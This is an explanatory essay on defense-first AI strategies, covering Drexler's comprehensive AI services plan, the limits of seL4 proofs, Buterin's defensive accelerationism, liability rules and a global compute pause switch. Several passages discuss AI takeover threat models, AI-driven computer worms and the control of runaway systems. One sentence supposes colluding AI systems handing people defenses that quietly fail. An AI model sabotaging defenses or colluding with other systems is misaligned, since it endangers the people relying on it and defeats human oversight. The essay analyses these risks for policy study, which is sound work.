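# Using powerful AI for defense first: d/acc, the democratic entente and AI cyber defense

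## What was the original proposal to use AI services for defense first?

A defense-first strategy aims to use powerful AI for protection before comparable AI is available for attack. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out an early and very ambitious version. Three later strategies share its central idea: Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism, plans for a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, and AI developers' practice of giving software defenders early access to their strongest models.

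The worry behind all of these proposals is that attackers may be able to use AI faster than defenders can. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program can help someone repair it or exploit it. An attacker can often exploit the flaw at once, while defenders have to test a repair and install it everywhere. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes research on computer worms run by AI agents. Each copy of the worm works out its own way into a machine, other copies retry machines that earlier attempts failed to infect, and there is no central server for defenders to shut down. Clark suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents to act like white blood cells.

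An AI agent here is an AI system that plans and takes many steps toward a goal with little human direction. An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for someone. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, adds that the service uses bounded resources and time. The categories overlap, since a self-driving car is an agent that provides a service. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

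Two more terms come from the study of war. The offense-defense balance is the amount of resources needed to attack relative to the amount needed to defend against the attack. The security dilemma is that one state's defensive measures can look like a threat to other states, which may then arm in response.

### Differential technological development

Drexler's plan builds on an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom thought no ban could fully stop a technology that promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories, and with something like a self-replicating nanomachine, a single violation could do irreversible harm. He thought people have more influence over how fast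 different technologies develop, and perhaps over which comes first. For nanotechnology, he therefore wanted defense systems in place before many independent powers acquired offensive capabilities. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) restated the principle, with special weight on technologies that raise or lower the risk to humanity's survival.

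People may not be able to choose which technology comes first, though. Bostrom considered a case in which dangerous replicators are much easier to build than an immune system against them, and several laboratories will soon have the necessary tools. He argued that a powerful state or coalition would then have to stop the tools from spreading until a defense existed, by persuasion if possible and by force as a last resort. Differential development thus depends on the offense-defense balance, that is, on whether someone can build a working defense soon enough and at a tolerable price. Bostrom saw superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as one way to shorten the dangerous wait, because it could speed up work on the defenses.

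### Capable services before dangerous agents

In the usual story about superintelligence, the highly capable AI is also the dangerous one. A general agent improves itself, surpasses everyone, and pursues its own goals without limit, while the people facing it have no comparable AI to help them.

Drexler thought this got the order of events wrong. He argued that AI comes out of research and development, which consists of many separate technical tasks. Developers can automate those tasks one by one, and each success helps them build further AI services faster. Eventually the whole collection can do whatever a general agent could do, because one of the services is building a new service for any task that comes up. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A favorite example is a translation system, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology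 and still only translate text.

In Drexler's model, people would have superhuman design and planning tools to use for defense before they had to face a superhuman agent. He thinks these tools could also do harm, because they serve any purpose, could strengthen bad actors, and make general agents easier to build. He expects someone to build such agents unless others actively prevent it, which is why his model needs a plan for defense.

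### The plan, step by step

Drexler set out the plan in Section 32 of his 2019 report. He claims that if the world first builds AI-based security on a very large scale, it need not fall to a superintelligent agent that arrives later, whatever that agent's goals.

The plan starts from Drexler's claim that AI services "will (or readily could)" reach a superintelligent level before general agents do. The words in parentheses make this forecast closer to a recommendation. Drexler argues that developers would have little reason to go straight for a general agent, since the same technology would give them equally capable services sooner and with less trouble.

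The next step is design exercises in which a red team devises attacks and a blue team devises defenses, a format that armed forces and computer security staff already use. Drexler would have superintelligent-level services play both sides, using physical simulations. The simulation can favor the attackers in the kind of technology they get, while giving the defenders more resources, by any factor the planners choose. For example, the red team might get a weapon that no laboratory yet knows how to build, while the blue team gets a thousand times as many sensors and interceptors.

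Favoring the attackers provides a safety margin, because a defense that holds against an exaggerated weapon should hold against a real one. The defenders' larger resources represent what a society could use if it started early and nobody interfered, so they are only as realistic as that assumption. Drexler also wants the exercises to reach a good approximation, at least in designs, of what Bostrom calls technological completion. They would survey nearly everything anyone could build, so that no unexamined weapon turns up afterward. This is conceivable only if the designers are superintelligent. The exercises would also produce a catalogue of the best attacks ever devised, which someone would have to guard.

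Then, before the threat arrives, the builders deploy the defenses that survived the exercises and give them more hardware and computing power than they seem to need. Drexler identifies this stage with differential technological development, since the designers have explored both attack and defense but the builders construct only the defense.

Surveillance and enforcement then continue for as long as the threat does. Drexler describes both as "physically-oriented". The people running the system need enough information to set a reliable upper bound on what a hostile actor or an AI system could physically do, but they don't need to work out what it intends. They compare that bound with cautious generalizations of the worst attacks from the exercises, and act to forestall a threat when it comes too close. Crude security might require harsh interventions, or tight limits on the physical resources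 anyone may control, but Drexler expects that well-designed security could get by with milder measures fitted to the situation. Bounding what every untrusted actor on Earth could build would still take an extraordinary amount of surveillance, even if the system ignores people's intentions.

Much of the proposal extends services that societies already run, from neighborhood policing to military intelligence and arms control. The big change is that the new services would be, in Drexler's phrase, "genuinely defensive". Deterrence relies on offensive weapons, so it worsens the security dilemma that the plan is meant to escape.

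### Why a superintelligent newcomer would lack superpowers

The argument that a prepared world could hold out depends partly on the definition of a "cognitive superpower", which Drexler discusses in section 31. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists several, including strategic planning, software hacking and social manipulation. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in that field substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. Whether a machine has one therefore depends on everyone else's abilities as well as its own, and at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time.

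Drexler uses a second word, supercapability, for an ability that is enormous by present standards. An AI system that finds software flaws a thousand times faster than any person has a supercapability. But if defenders have been running equally good systems for years and have already repaired the flaws, the new system has no hacking superpower, even though it is just as capable.

The distinction between a supercapability and a superpower is sound, but it is less reassuring than it first seems. Drexler grants that AI-driven AI research could put the first developer far ahead of the second, and a wide gap is what turns a supercapability into a superpower. (Section 34 leaves open whether development will be concentrated or dispersed.) Preparation shifts the imbalance in favor of the defenders, who in Drexler's scenarios may have arbitrarily large advantages in resources, so it matters a great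 deal who the defenders are. The definition of a superpower also concerns domination, and an actor far weaker than the rest of the world combined could still do terrible damage where attacking takes few resources, as with Bostrom's replicators.

### seL4 and the limits of proof

Drexler's most concrete example of a strong defense comes from software. He says practical operating systems can already provide security guarantees that are mathematically provable and "hence unhackable", and cites seL4 as one.

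seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls, among other things, which programs can reach which parts of a computer's memory. Its developers stated in formal logic what the kernel should do. They then used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to establish that the kernel's code behaves that way. On some processors the proof extends to the binary code that the machine actually runs. It follows, as the seL4 project explains, that whole classes of common programming error are absent. One is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and gives an attacker a way in.

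A proof covers every case within its assumptions, so no attacker, however intelligent, will find a buffer overflow in the verified code. Testing can't guarantee this, because a more capable attacker may find a flaw that the tester missed. The guarantee is appealing for a plan that has to hold against minds better than any that exist now.

However, the proofs rest on assumptions that an attacker could exploit if they fail to hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take on trust. On ARM processors, this includes about 340 lines of low-level assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved, because they could overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing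 channels, through which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. Sison (2026) describes work to prove protection against these channels, but recounts earlier tests in which the x86 and Arm processors lacked ways to clear some of their internal state, so some timing channels on those chips were impossible to close. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs for a multi-core version of the kernel as work still under way.

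A verified kernel also doesn't make the whole computer verified. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick warns users that a system built on seL4 can still fail to keep its parts isolated if they design it or set it up badly, and that "verified" does not mean free of bugs.

"Unhackable" is therefore too strong a word, because an able attacker will ignore the kernel code and target the chip, a device driver, an application, or the person who holds the password. The proof still helps the defense, since it leaves far fewer places to watch. But most of Drexler's plan concerns physical security, where the example is less helpful. The seL4 developers point out that any proof rests on assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check by other means. A worldwide defense against unknown weapons would depend largely on such assumptions.

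### What the plan takes for granted

Above all, the plan needs time. Drexler writes of "unopposed preparation" and supposes that civilizations would devote enormous resources to a goal this important. His argument establishes, at most, that powerful services can come before dangerous agents. It does not establish how long the interval would last, and nearly everything else in the plan depends on that. Drexler says that, unless someone imposes constraints, the services that design the defenses could also design a general agent. Anyone who hopes to dominate the world and sees a worldwide defense being built has a strong reason to act before it is finished. Construction also takes longer than design. A superintelligent service might produce a blueprint in an afternoon, but people would still have to manufacture and install the sensors.

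Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, partly supports the idea that AI services would come first. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before any single superhuman general system existed. But he doubted that the services would stay competitive. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also thought many tasks are hard to divide. To write his response, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind almost throughout. He added that systems that learn their own internal structure were already outperforming systems whose structure people had designed. If Ngo is right, ordinary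 commercial pressure would shorten the period between the arrival of such services and that of a superhuman general system, even if nobody were seeking conquest.

Later developments in AI support Ngo on this point. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) faults the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, single large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Drexler himself wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023) that language models may make general agents more directly accessible than people had thought.

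The security services must also be impartial. If they protect one bloc and can coerce its rivals, the security dilemma returns, because a system able to see and stop any physical threat can enforce its owner's will just as easily. Drexler stipulates impartiality and sets aside the "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people perceive and want. In an earlier talk that shares the report's title, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) asserted that security systems could someday be "both benign and effective" and hoped for a form of surveillance that people would find attractive, but he offered no mechanism that would keep it so. Cirkovic, replying to Bostrom's vulnerable-world paper, argued that expanding surveillance and policing, even with good intentions, is a reason to give extra priority to preventing totalitarianism.

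Drexler argues that the plan doesn't need an aligned general agent. Instead, AI services would do bounded tasks. They would propose strategies, people would choose among them, and only fast tactical responses would run automatically. He cites US nuclear strategy as a precedent, since planners revised it over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Diverse AI systems would check one another's work, and Drexler thinks collusion among them would require peculiar and fragile conditions.

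This avoids one alignment problem but leaves smaller ones. Each service still has to do what its users intend, and Drexler concedes that services working together could develop unintended, agent-like behavior. Ngo worried most about the service that coordinates the others. To allocate them across large and changing tasks, it would probably need broad knowledge of the world and very long plans. It then starts to resemble the general agent that the plan was meant to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would break the coordinator down into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a system could compete.

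### The alternative Drexler rejected

Writers on superintelligence often imagined a different plan, in which someone builds an extremely powerful agent with the right values and it takes control of the world for everyone's benefit. Drexler thought it impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that they would trust to optimize the world. He also thought that an attempt to take control, open or secret, would probably provoke powerful actors into striking first. In the 2018 talk, he pointed out that taking over the world would include overthrowing the government of China, presumably at the first attempt, against surveillance and AI systems of unknown strength. He doubted that an intelligent system would recommend trying.

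The proposal's main strength is that people who disagree about values can still agree that they do not want to be attacked, and physical security is a much smaller goal than the best possible future. But the defensive plan also carries the danger of a first strike. If a network were being built to watch and restrain every untrusted actor, a powerful state might well attack it before it was complete.

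Drexler's answer was that advanced AI would expand production so much that, with a good distribution, nearly everyone could be much better off, including the government of China, today's billionaires and the rural poor of Africa. With that much to gain, the main powers might prefer a stable settlement to a fight. This hope depends more on politics than on technology, because governments would have to believe in the abundance before it arrived and trust one another while the defenses were being built.

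Drexler presents section 32 as an abstract sketch and says that it raises more questions than he can explore there. The questions include what the security policies should be, how physical enforcement should work, how to entrench a constitution, and how far different systems of law could coexist. Drexler also asks how the perceived interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align well enough to produce an outcome that most people would approve. He does not say in that section who would run the first design exercises, who would pay for the defenses, or what the builders should do if a major power refused to go along, the case in which Bostrom had been prepared to use force.

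## What does defensive accelerationism ask people to build?

Drexler left open who would build his worldwide defense. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, would prefer that many people in many places, rather than a single builder, speed up technologies that protect everyone, whoever is in power. He calls this program defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. The d also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin acknowledges that the core idea is differential technological development under a new name, with more weight on liberty and democracy.

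Buterin introduced the name d/acc in November 2023. A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who trusted markets to deliver technology, had published a manifesto calling for enthusiasm about it. An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wanted faster progress in every field. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with much of this. He noted that life expectancy rose so much over the twentieth century that the world wars look like temporary dips, and he thought delaying technology by even ten years would do a great deal of harm.

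Buterin disagreed with the accelerationists about whether people need to steer technological progress. New technology often repairs the damage done by older technology, but only when people set out to make that happen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after public concern led companies and governments to fund decades of research. He did not expect the pursuit of profit to lead to such improvements automatically.

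Buterin also thought AI was a special case, because it might become a new kind of mind that overtakes humanity and could wipe it out. It could also remove an old limit on tyranny. The rulers of large empires could not watch everyone, and they had to rely on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. AI can watch everyone, and robots can replace the soldiers who might refuse. He feared that a few hundred people could use such tools to control a country forever.

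This fear shapes the whole program, because many proposals for making AI safe would create such a group. Buterin objected to plans that rely on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. As an example, he cited OpenAI's board, which had just tried and failed to dismiss the company's chief executive without explaining why. Three years later, Buterin (2026) repeated the objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*, opposing the idea that well-meaning AI companies should race ahead of the rest.

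### Mountains and steppe

Buterin argues from geography that safety and freedom can go together, though it doesn't follow that dispersed defense would be enough. He says that easy attack leaves people under constant threat and eventually ruled by the strongest, while easy defense lets small communities refuse to be ruled. One of his examples is Switzerland, which gives much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and whose mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbors. Another is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the political scientist James C. Scott described peoples who stayed independent of states. The Eurasian steppe is the opposite case, and Buterin said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization with a podcast, that life there bred a habit of conquering or being conquered.

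There are many exceptions. Afghanistan and North Korea are mountainous, but neither has a liberal government. Denmark is flat and fell to Germany within hours in 1940, yet it is one of the freest countries in the world. Japan was very hard to invade in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but a hereditary military government ruled it and restricted foreign trade. Cossack communities on the steppe elected their leaders. The French army invaded Switzerland in 1798 despite its mountains.

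Buterin (2025) gives another exception in *d/acc: one year later*, where he says that he wants defense like Switzerland's, not like that of medieval lords in their castles. A castle was an excellent defense for its time, but it also helped its owner dominate the farmers outside, who could not afford one.

Mountains and seas protect a territory from outsiders, so they protect its rulers, good or bad. These cases therefore support a narrower claim, that easy defense favors liberty when ordinary people can also use it against their own rulers. Zomia is better evidence for this than Switzerland. For d/acc, then, who can afford a defense matters as much as how well it works. A cheap air filter in every home fits the argument far better than a missile shield owned by a defense ministry.

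### Four kinds of defense

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four fields. Two cover physical defense, one at the scale of buildings and supply lines and the other at the scale of microbes. The third, cyber defense, covers attacks on computers, and the fourth, information defense, covers scams, rumors and disputed claims. Reasonable people agree on who the attacker is in cyber defense but often disagree in information defense.

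For large-scale physical defense, Buterin cares more about keeping people alive when supplies stop than about shooting down missiles. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blasts and radiation. If a war knocked out a region's grid and ports, a village with its own solar panels, batteries and crops could keep its water pumps running until repairs came, and it could not use the panels to attack its neighbors. His model is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped Ukraine stay connected after the Russian invasion, though it fits d/acc awkwardly because one company runs it and can decide who gets a connection. Buterin is warier of military hardware, because someone who starts building weapons to help Ukraine may find a very different war under way a year later.

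Buterin's most detailed example is biological. In the interview, he imagined that someone releases an airborne virus that kills 45 percent of the people it infects and has a long incubation period. Its basic reproduction number is 18, meaning each case infects 18 others when nobody is protected. Today such a virus would reach every major city before anyone responded. In Buterin's better-prepared world, laboratories that test sewage and volunteers who scan social media for reports of illness notice it early, and so many people are looking that no government can hide it. Filters or ultraviolet lamps clear a virus particle from a room in about a minute instead of an hour, which he thinks might cut the reproduction number to nine or less. Within days, local workshops start making a nasal spray vaccine that people can give themselves.

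Much depends on the vaccine, as some rough arithmetic shows. An outbreak shrinks only when each case infects fewer than one other person, so with a reproduction number of nine, something still has to prevent about 89 percent of the remaining infections. In a milder scenario in Buterin's 2025 essay, set in 2042, 60 percent of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, and the disease dies out. If those precautions worked perfectly and people mixed evenly, they would cut transmission by 60 percent, which is enough to stop a virus with a reproduction number below 2.5 but would only bring nine down to 3.6. In the worst case, the filters would have to do much better than halve transmission, or the vaccine would have to come very fast. Filters still have a political advantage over lockdowns, because they also protect people who distrust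 the government and would ignore its orders.

Buterin's cyber example is a way for websites to check that visitors are human without identifying them. Websites often make visitors pick out pictures of fire hydrants, especially visitors who hide their location or connect from a country that rich countries distrust. The sites want to stop one attacker from posing as thousands of people. Buterin would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement while revealing nothing else. The visitor's device proves that its owner holds, say, a valid passport, and produces an identifier that nobody can trace back to that person. The same passport always yields the same identifier, so an attacker with one passport gets one identity. The method still relies on whoever issues the passports, since a government that prints false ones can create false visitors.

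For information defense, a favorite example is Community Notes, through which users of the social network X attach corrections to one another's posts. If the system simply counted votes, the larger political camp would decide what was true. Instead it fits a model to all the votes at once. In simplified form, the model predicts each vote like this:

vote = user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

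Friendliness is a user's general tendency to approve of notes. Polarity is a position on a scale that the algorithm infers from voting patterns, and in practice it largely tracks left and right. If a partisan note has a polarity of +1 and a helpfulness of zero, users at +1 will like it and users at −1 will dislike it. The polarity term already accounts for the approval of the +1 users, so the note's helpfulness stays near zero however many of them vote for it. When users at both ends approve of a note, polarity can't account for the votes, so the model gives the note a higher helpfulness score. X displays the notes that score well. One corrected the novelist Stephen King, who had posted that Covid was killing more than 1,000 people a day when the figure was for a month.

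Buterin conceded that notes sometimes appeared only after a false claim had spread, and that people worried about large groups of accounts voting to remove them. Because the method measures agreement between camps, it can also fail when both camps are wrong about the same thing.

### Tools that serve both sides

Technologies are harder to sort into offensive and defensive than these examples suggest. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, raised the problem within days of the first essay. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he observed that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. A group could also kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen thought most technologies were dual-use in some sense.

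Buterin had expected this objection. He wrote that "freedom" and "equality" also have unclear edges, and people still find the ideas useful. That reply is fair for air filters but less convincing for AI, because an AI system that can find a weakness can help attackers as well as defenders.

Buterin's strongest argument for dual-use AI is a thought experiment about software. Suppose that everyone, including attackers, has a perfect tool for finding bugs. Defenders win because developers will run the tool on their code before they release it, leaving no bugs for attackers to find.

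The reasoning holds for new programs whose developers make the effort, but it is much weaker for a hospital that runs ten-year-old software and has nobody to update it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with lagging security, notes that forecasts in which investment favors the defender assume that companies will invest. If only attackers invest, they have the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive AI and shift the offense-defense balance in ways that are hard to predict.

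*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that settling whether attackers or defenders are ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push the balance toward defense either way. A builder could apply that idea to each tool by asking whether releasing it to particular people would make successful attacks rarer.

### Who would pay, and for how long?

Nielsen's other main objection was economic. Safety is often a public good. People who benefit from a neighbor's precautions have little reason to pay for them, so markets supply too little safety. The companies that made the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin had said that pursuing profit would not take technology in the right direction, but he had not said how to change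 the market.

At first Buterin relied mostly on persuasion, hoping that engineers would find the vision attractive and choose their projects accordingly. This makes d/acc depend on a culture, which can fade once its founders are gone. Engineers fifty years from now will have their own employers and rivals, and may drop the criteria or keep only the name. Buterin has already seen something like this at Ethereum. He told 80,000 Hours that when he praises a goal, people change perhaps 10 percent of what they do and redescribe the other 90 percent as part of his vision. He replied that any ideology has this problem and that good ideas need "teeth".

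His later answer includes a better way to give money away. People are bad at judging large totals. In a well-known study he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. In his scheme, called deep funding, jurors therefore answer smaller questions, such as which of two software projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. They answer only a random sample of these questions. Competing AI models estimate the rest, and the scheme combines the models in whatever way best matches the jurors' answers. This lets a few careful human judgments guide payments to a very large number of projects.

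But this method only divides up money that someone has already provided, and doesn't give anyone a reason to provide enough. A program to defend civilization needs steady funding, and much of the early money for d/acc's biological projects came from luck. Strangers gave Buterin a large supply of a joke cryptocurrency, which turned out to be worth far more than he expected.

### Liability

Buterin found the criticism from people who worried about AI safety and expected superintelligence soon most compelling. They said his defenses would work if there were half a century to build them, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. They argued that someone would also have to slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin asked what rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

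Vitalik Buterin distrusted rules too closely fitted to current technology. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the time he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. Legal liability should stay useful longer, because it depends on the damage someone causes, whatever the technology.

Buterin would place liability first on users, who decide what an AI system does. He expects that they would then prefer tools that follow their instructions closely to AI agents that run on their own. But a user may be anonymous, or far too poor to pay for a catastrophe. He therefore also accepts liability for deployers, who run AI as a service, and for developers, who build it, since both have money and some control over safety. Liability is hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download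 and run without a deployer. Buterin thought this was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed.

He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. If an AI system broke into a laboratory's DNA synthesizer and made a pathogen, for example, the laboratory would owe damages. Every laboratory and data center would then have a financial reason to improve its security. This partly answers Nielsen, because it makes careless owners pay for risks they now impose on everyone else.

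Liability works less well as the harm grows. No company could pay for the damage from a deadly pandemic, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability also does little to restrain armed forces, which governments usually exempt from their own rules, and Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

### A switch for the world's computing power

If liability did not seem strong enough, Buterin would add a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. The quality of AI has long depended on computing power, so he thinks such a cut could decide whether people manage to stop a runaway system. They would make the cut only after warning signs of catastrophe, and would use the time to prepare. Buterin believes a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a century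 of complacency.

In the more advanced version of the idea, manufacturers would build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if the chip received digital signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the signers could not shut down one country's data centers while keeping another's running. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, where everyone could see them.

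The chip needs all three signatures, so any one of the bodies can start a pause by withholding its own, and all three must sign to end it. This makes sense if the greatest danger is failing to stop in time. It also means that anyone who bribes, hacks or deadlocks a single body could shut down most of the world's large-scale AI. Defenders would lose computing power along with everyone else, which is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on AI for protection. The switch would also work only on hardware that contains the chip. A government that made its own hardware might leave the chip out, so Buterin would use random inspections.

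A worldwide off switch looks very much like the central power that d/acc is supposed to avoid. Buterin himself had warned in the 80,000 Hours interview about the global machinery that a pause would probably need: "once that lever exists, lots of people will try to gain control of it".

In the 2025 essay, he answered that careful design can limit what the switch does. It would affect every machine or none, so a government would find it hard to exempt its own military. He thinks having to go online for a signature every week is annoying enough to discourage anyone from extending the system to laptops. Until a crisis comes, the switch would do developers little harm. Buterin contrasts it with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win a decisive lead in AI and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin wants any limits to apply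 to everyone equally, with governments doing the hard work of agreeing on them.

This prevents favoritism better than it prevents coercion. The signers could not single out an enemy, but each could threaten to stop everybody, which would be a powerful bargaining tool. A country with most of the world's AI data centers would also lose far more from an equal pause than a country with none. Still, a switch that nobody can use against a chosen target is safer than one that a single government controls, and Buterin presents it only as a stopgap. He expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

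The pause may also be too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, does not expect one or two years to be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international agreement.

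### Could these defenses stop a superintelligence?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, raised an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai argues that advanced AI will probably speed up research in every field, and that civilization might be destroyed if attack beats defense in just one of them. Many people worry most about biology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an engineered pathogen could spread long before there was a cure. It also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, a costly American program that failed to make nuclear missiles obsolete.

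Buterin replied that a strong defense in one field can make up for a weak one in another. Cannons defeated castles, but he isn't sure that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. Clean indoor air is another example because it protects people from many pathogens without a separate cure for each.

Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. If no such recipes exist, he finds d/acc very sensible. If they do exist, the only protection may be not to discover them, and d/acc does not explain how to avoid discovering them. Deterrence may not be enough either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that in a lightly governed world people would need a real defense against each offensive technology, which may be hopeless if some are much easier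 to use as weapons than to stop.

*AI 2027*, by Lifland and colleagues, describes a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) pointed out that the scenario gives AI enormous industrial power by 2030. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by then, he argued, the second-strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines superhuman attackers and ordinary human defenders, but it requires the second-strongest AI to be on humanity's side. If people depended on AI systems to design their defenses and those systems were working together, the systems could supply defenses that failed.

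The second-strongest AI might also be much too weak, as Buterin explained in his interview. If two AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate and one starts out twice as capable, it stays twice as capable. But if the growth rate itself rises with capability, the gap widens. For example, under the equation dx/dt = x², a system that starts at 2 approaches infinity at time 0.5, when one that started at 1 has only reached 2. No real system becomes infinitely capable, but an early lead could still grow until the runner-up's defenses hardly mattered.

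Buterin does not expect filters and secure software to hold off superintelligence forever. In *My techno-optimism*, he wrote that someone will eventually build an AI system that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can stop every small group from trying, and that people working tools with their hands will be no match for it. His long-term plan is for humans to become superintelligent too. Developers would first make AI tools that people steer closely, then connect brains to computers, and perhaps one day copy minds into machines. He wants open-source groups to lead this work, because a company that can read and write to people's brains would have a frightening amount of power.

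Wiblin thought this would come too late, since dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years. He also doubted that the human part would be useful, and compared the idea to building an airplane around a bird. Buterin answered that intelligence is different from flight because so much of it consists of dealing with other people, and that today's AI systems already learn from what humans have written and filmed. He conceded that competition might eventually push the human part out.

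## Has defensive accelerationism produced defenses that work?

Defensive accelerationism has attracted a lot of money but produced few finished defenses. The best-tested one that its supporters cite, the Community Notes system on X, is almost three years older than the name d/acc. Some of the newest funding also comes without Buterin's condition that defenses should spread power.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin listed what had gone well in the year since he proposed d/acc. Work on open-source vaccines had advanced, and people better understood the value of healthy indoor air. Community Notes was still helping, prediction markets had a breakthrough year, and zero-knowledge proofs had reached government identity systems. Nearly all of this work began before he coined the term. The clearest product of d/acc itself was a day of talks at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, rather than a defense.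 Buterin was pleased to see people from very different fields there take a real interest in one another's work, which may lead to new defenses.

### Who paid, and for what

The most direct attempt to build something under the new name was a startup program at the investment company Entrepreneurs First. Matt Clifford, one of the company's co-founders, had helped the British government organize its 2023 AI safety summit. Clifford (2024) explained in *Introducing def/acc at EF* that the program would pay founders' living costs for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. If Entrepreneurs First then chose to invest in a company, it would pay $125,000 for 8 percent of the shares and provide another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Microsoft offered startups in the autumn cohort up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits.

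It is hard to tell what the defensive program produced. On his website, Clifford says all the companies built at Entrepreneurs First are together worth more than $16 billion and names some of them, but he doesn't say which came out of that program.

Clifford also changed the idea. He contrasted "blunt the spear", meaning bans and regulation, with "strengthen the shield". One of his examples of a shield was missile defense, the kind of hardware that makes Buterin wary. Clifford asked which technologies could preserve human agency, but he didn't make dispersed control a condition of funding.

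Buterin's own biological fund, Balvi, is older than d/acc. In 2021 he donated a huge amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency strangers had sent him, to fight Covid in India. According to CoinGape's *ETH Founder Buterin’s $100 Mln Shiba Inu Fund Backs Anti-COVID Efforts*, about $100 million of it came back to him in early 2022, and he used it to set up Balvi. Philanthropic People (2023) reports that the fund gave $5.3 million to the University of New South Wales for a tool to spot outbreaks early and $15 million to the University of California San Diego for a new Airborne Institute. The University of Maryland received $9.4 million to study germicidal ultraviolet light.

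Larger sums later came from the AI industry, under the name "resilience". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants when Wojciech Zaremba described the program in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The grants fund work on engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money pays for the kind of defenses Buterin had in mind. One grant gives $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in sewage and nasal swabs.

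OpenAI has also adopted the phrase "defensive acceleration". Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced free access to GPT-Rosalind, an AI model for biology, for developers of defensive tools. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous ones. Applicants can come from any country, but OpenAI decides which ones to trust. OpenAI's cyber program, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, comes with a further $1 billion commitment.

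AI companies have good reason to vet users, because a model that helps design a vaccine might also help someone design a pathogen. But vetting lets a company choose who can use the model for defense, and d/acc was meant to disperse that kind of power.

### Community Notes

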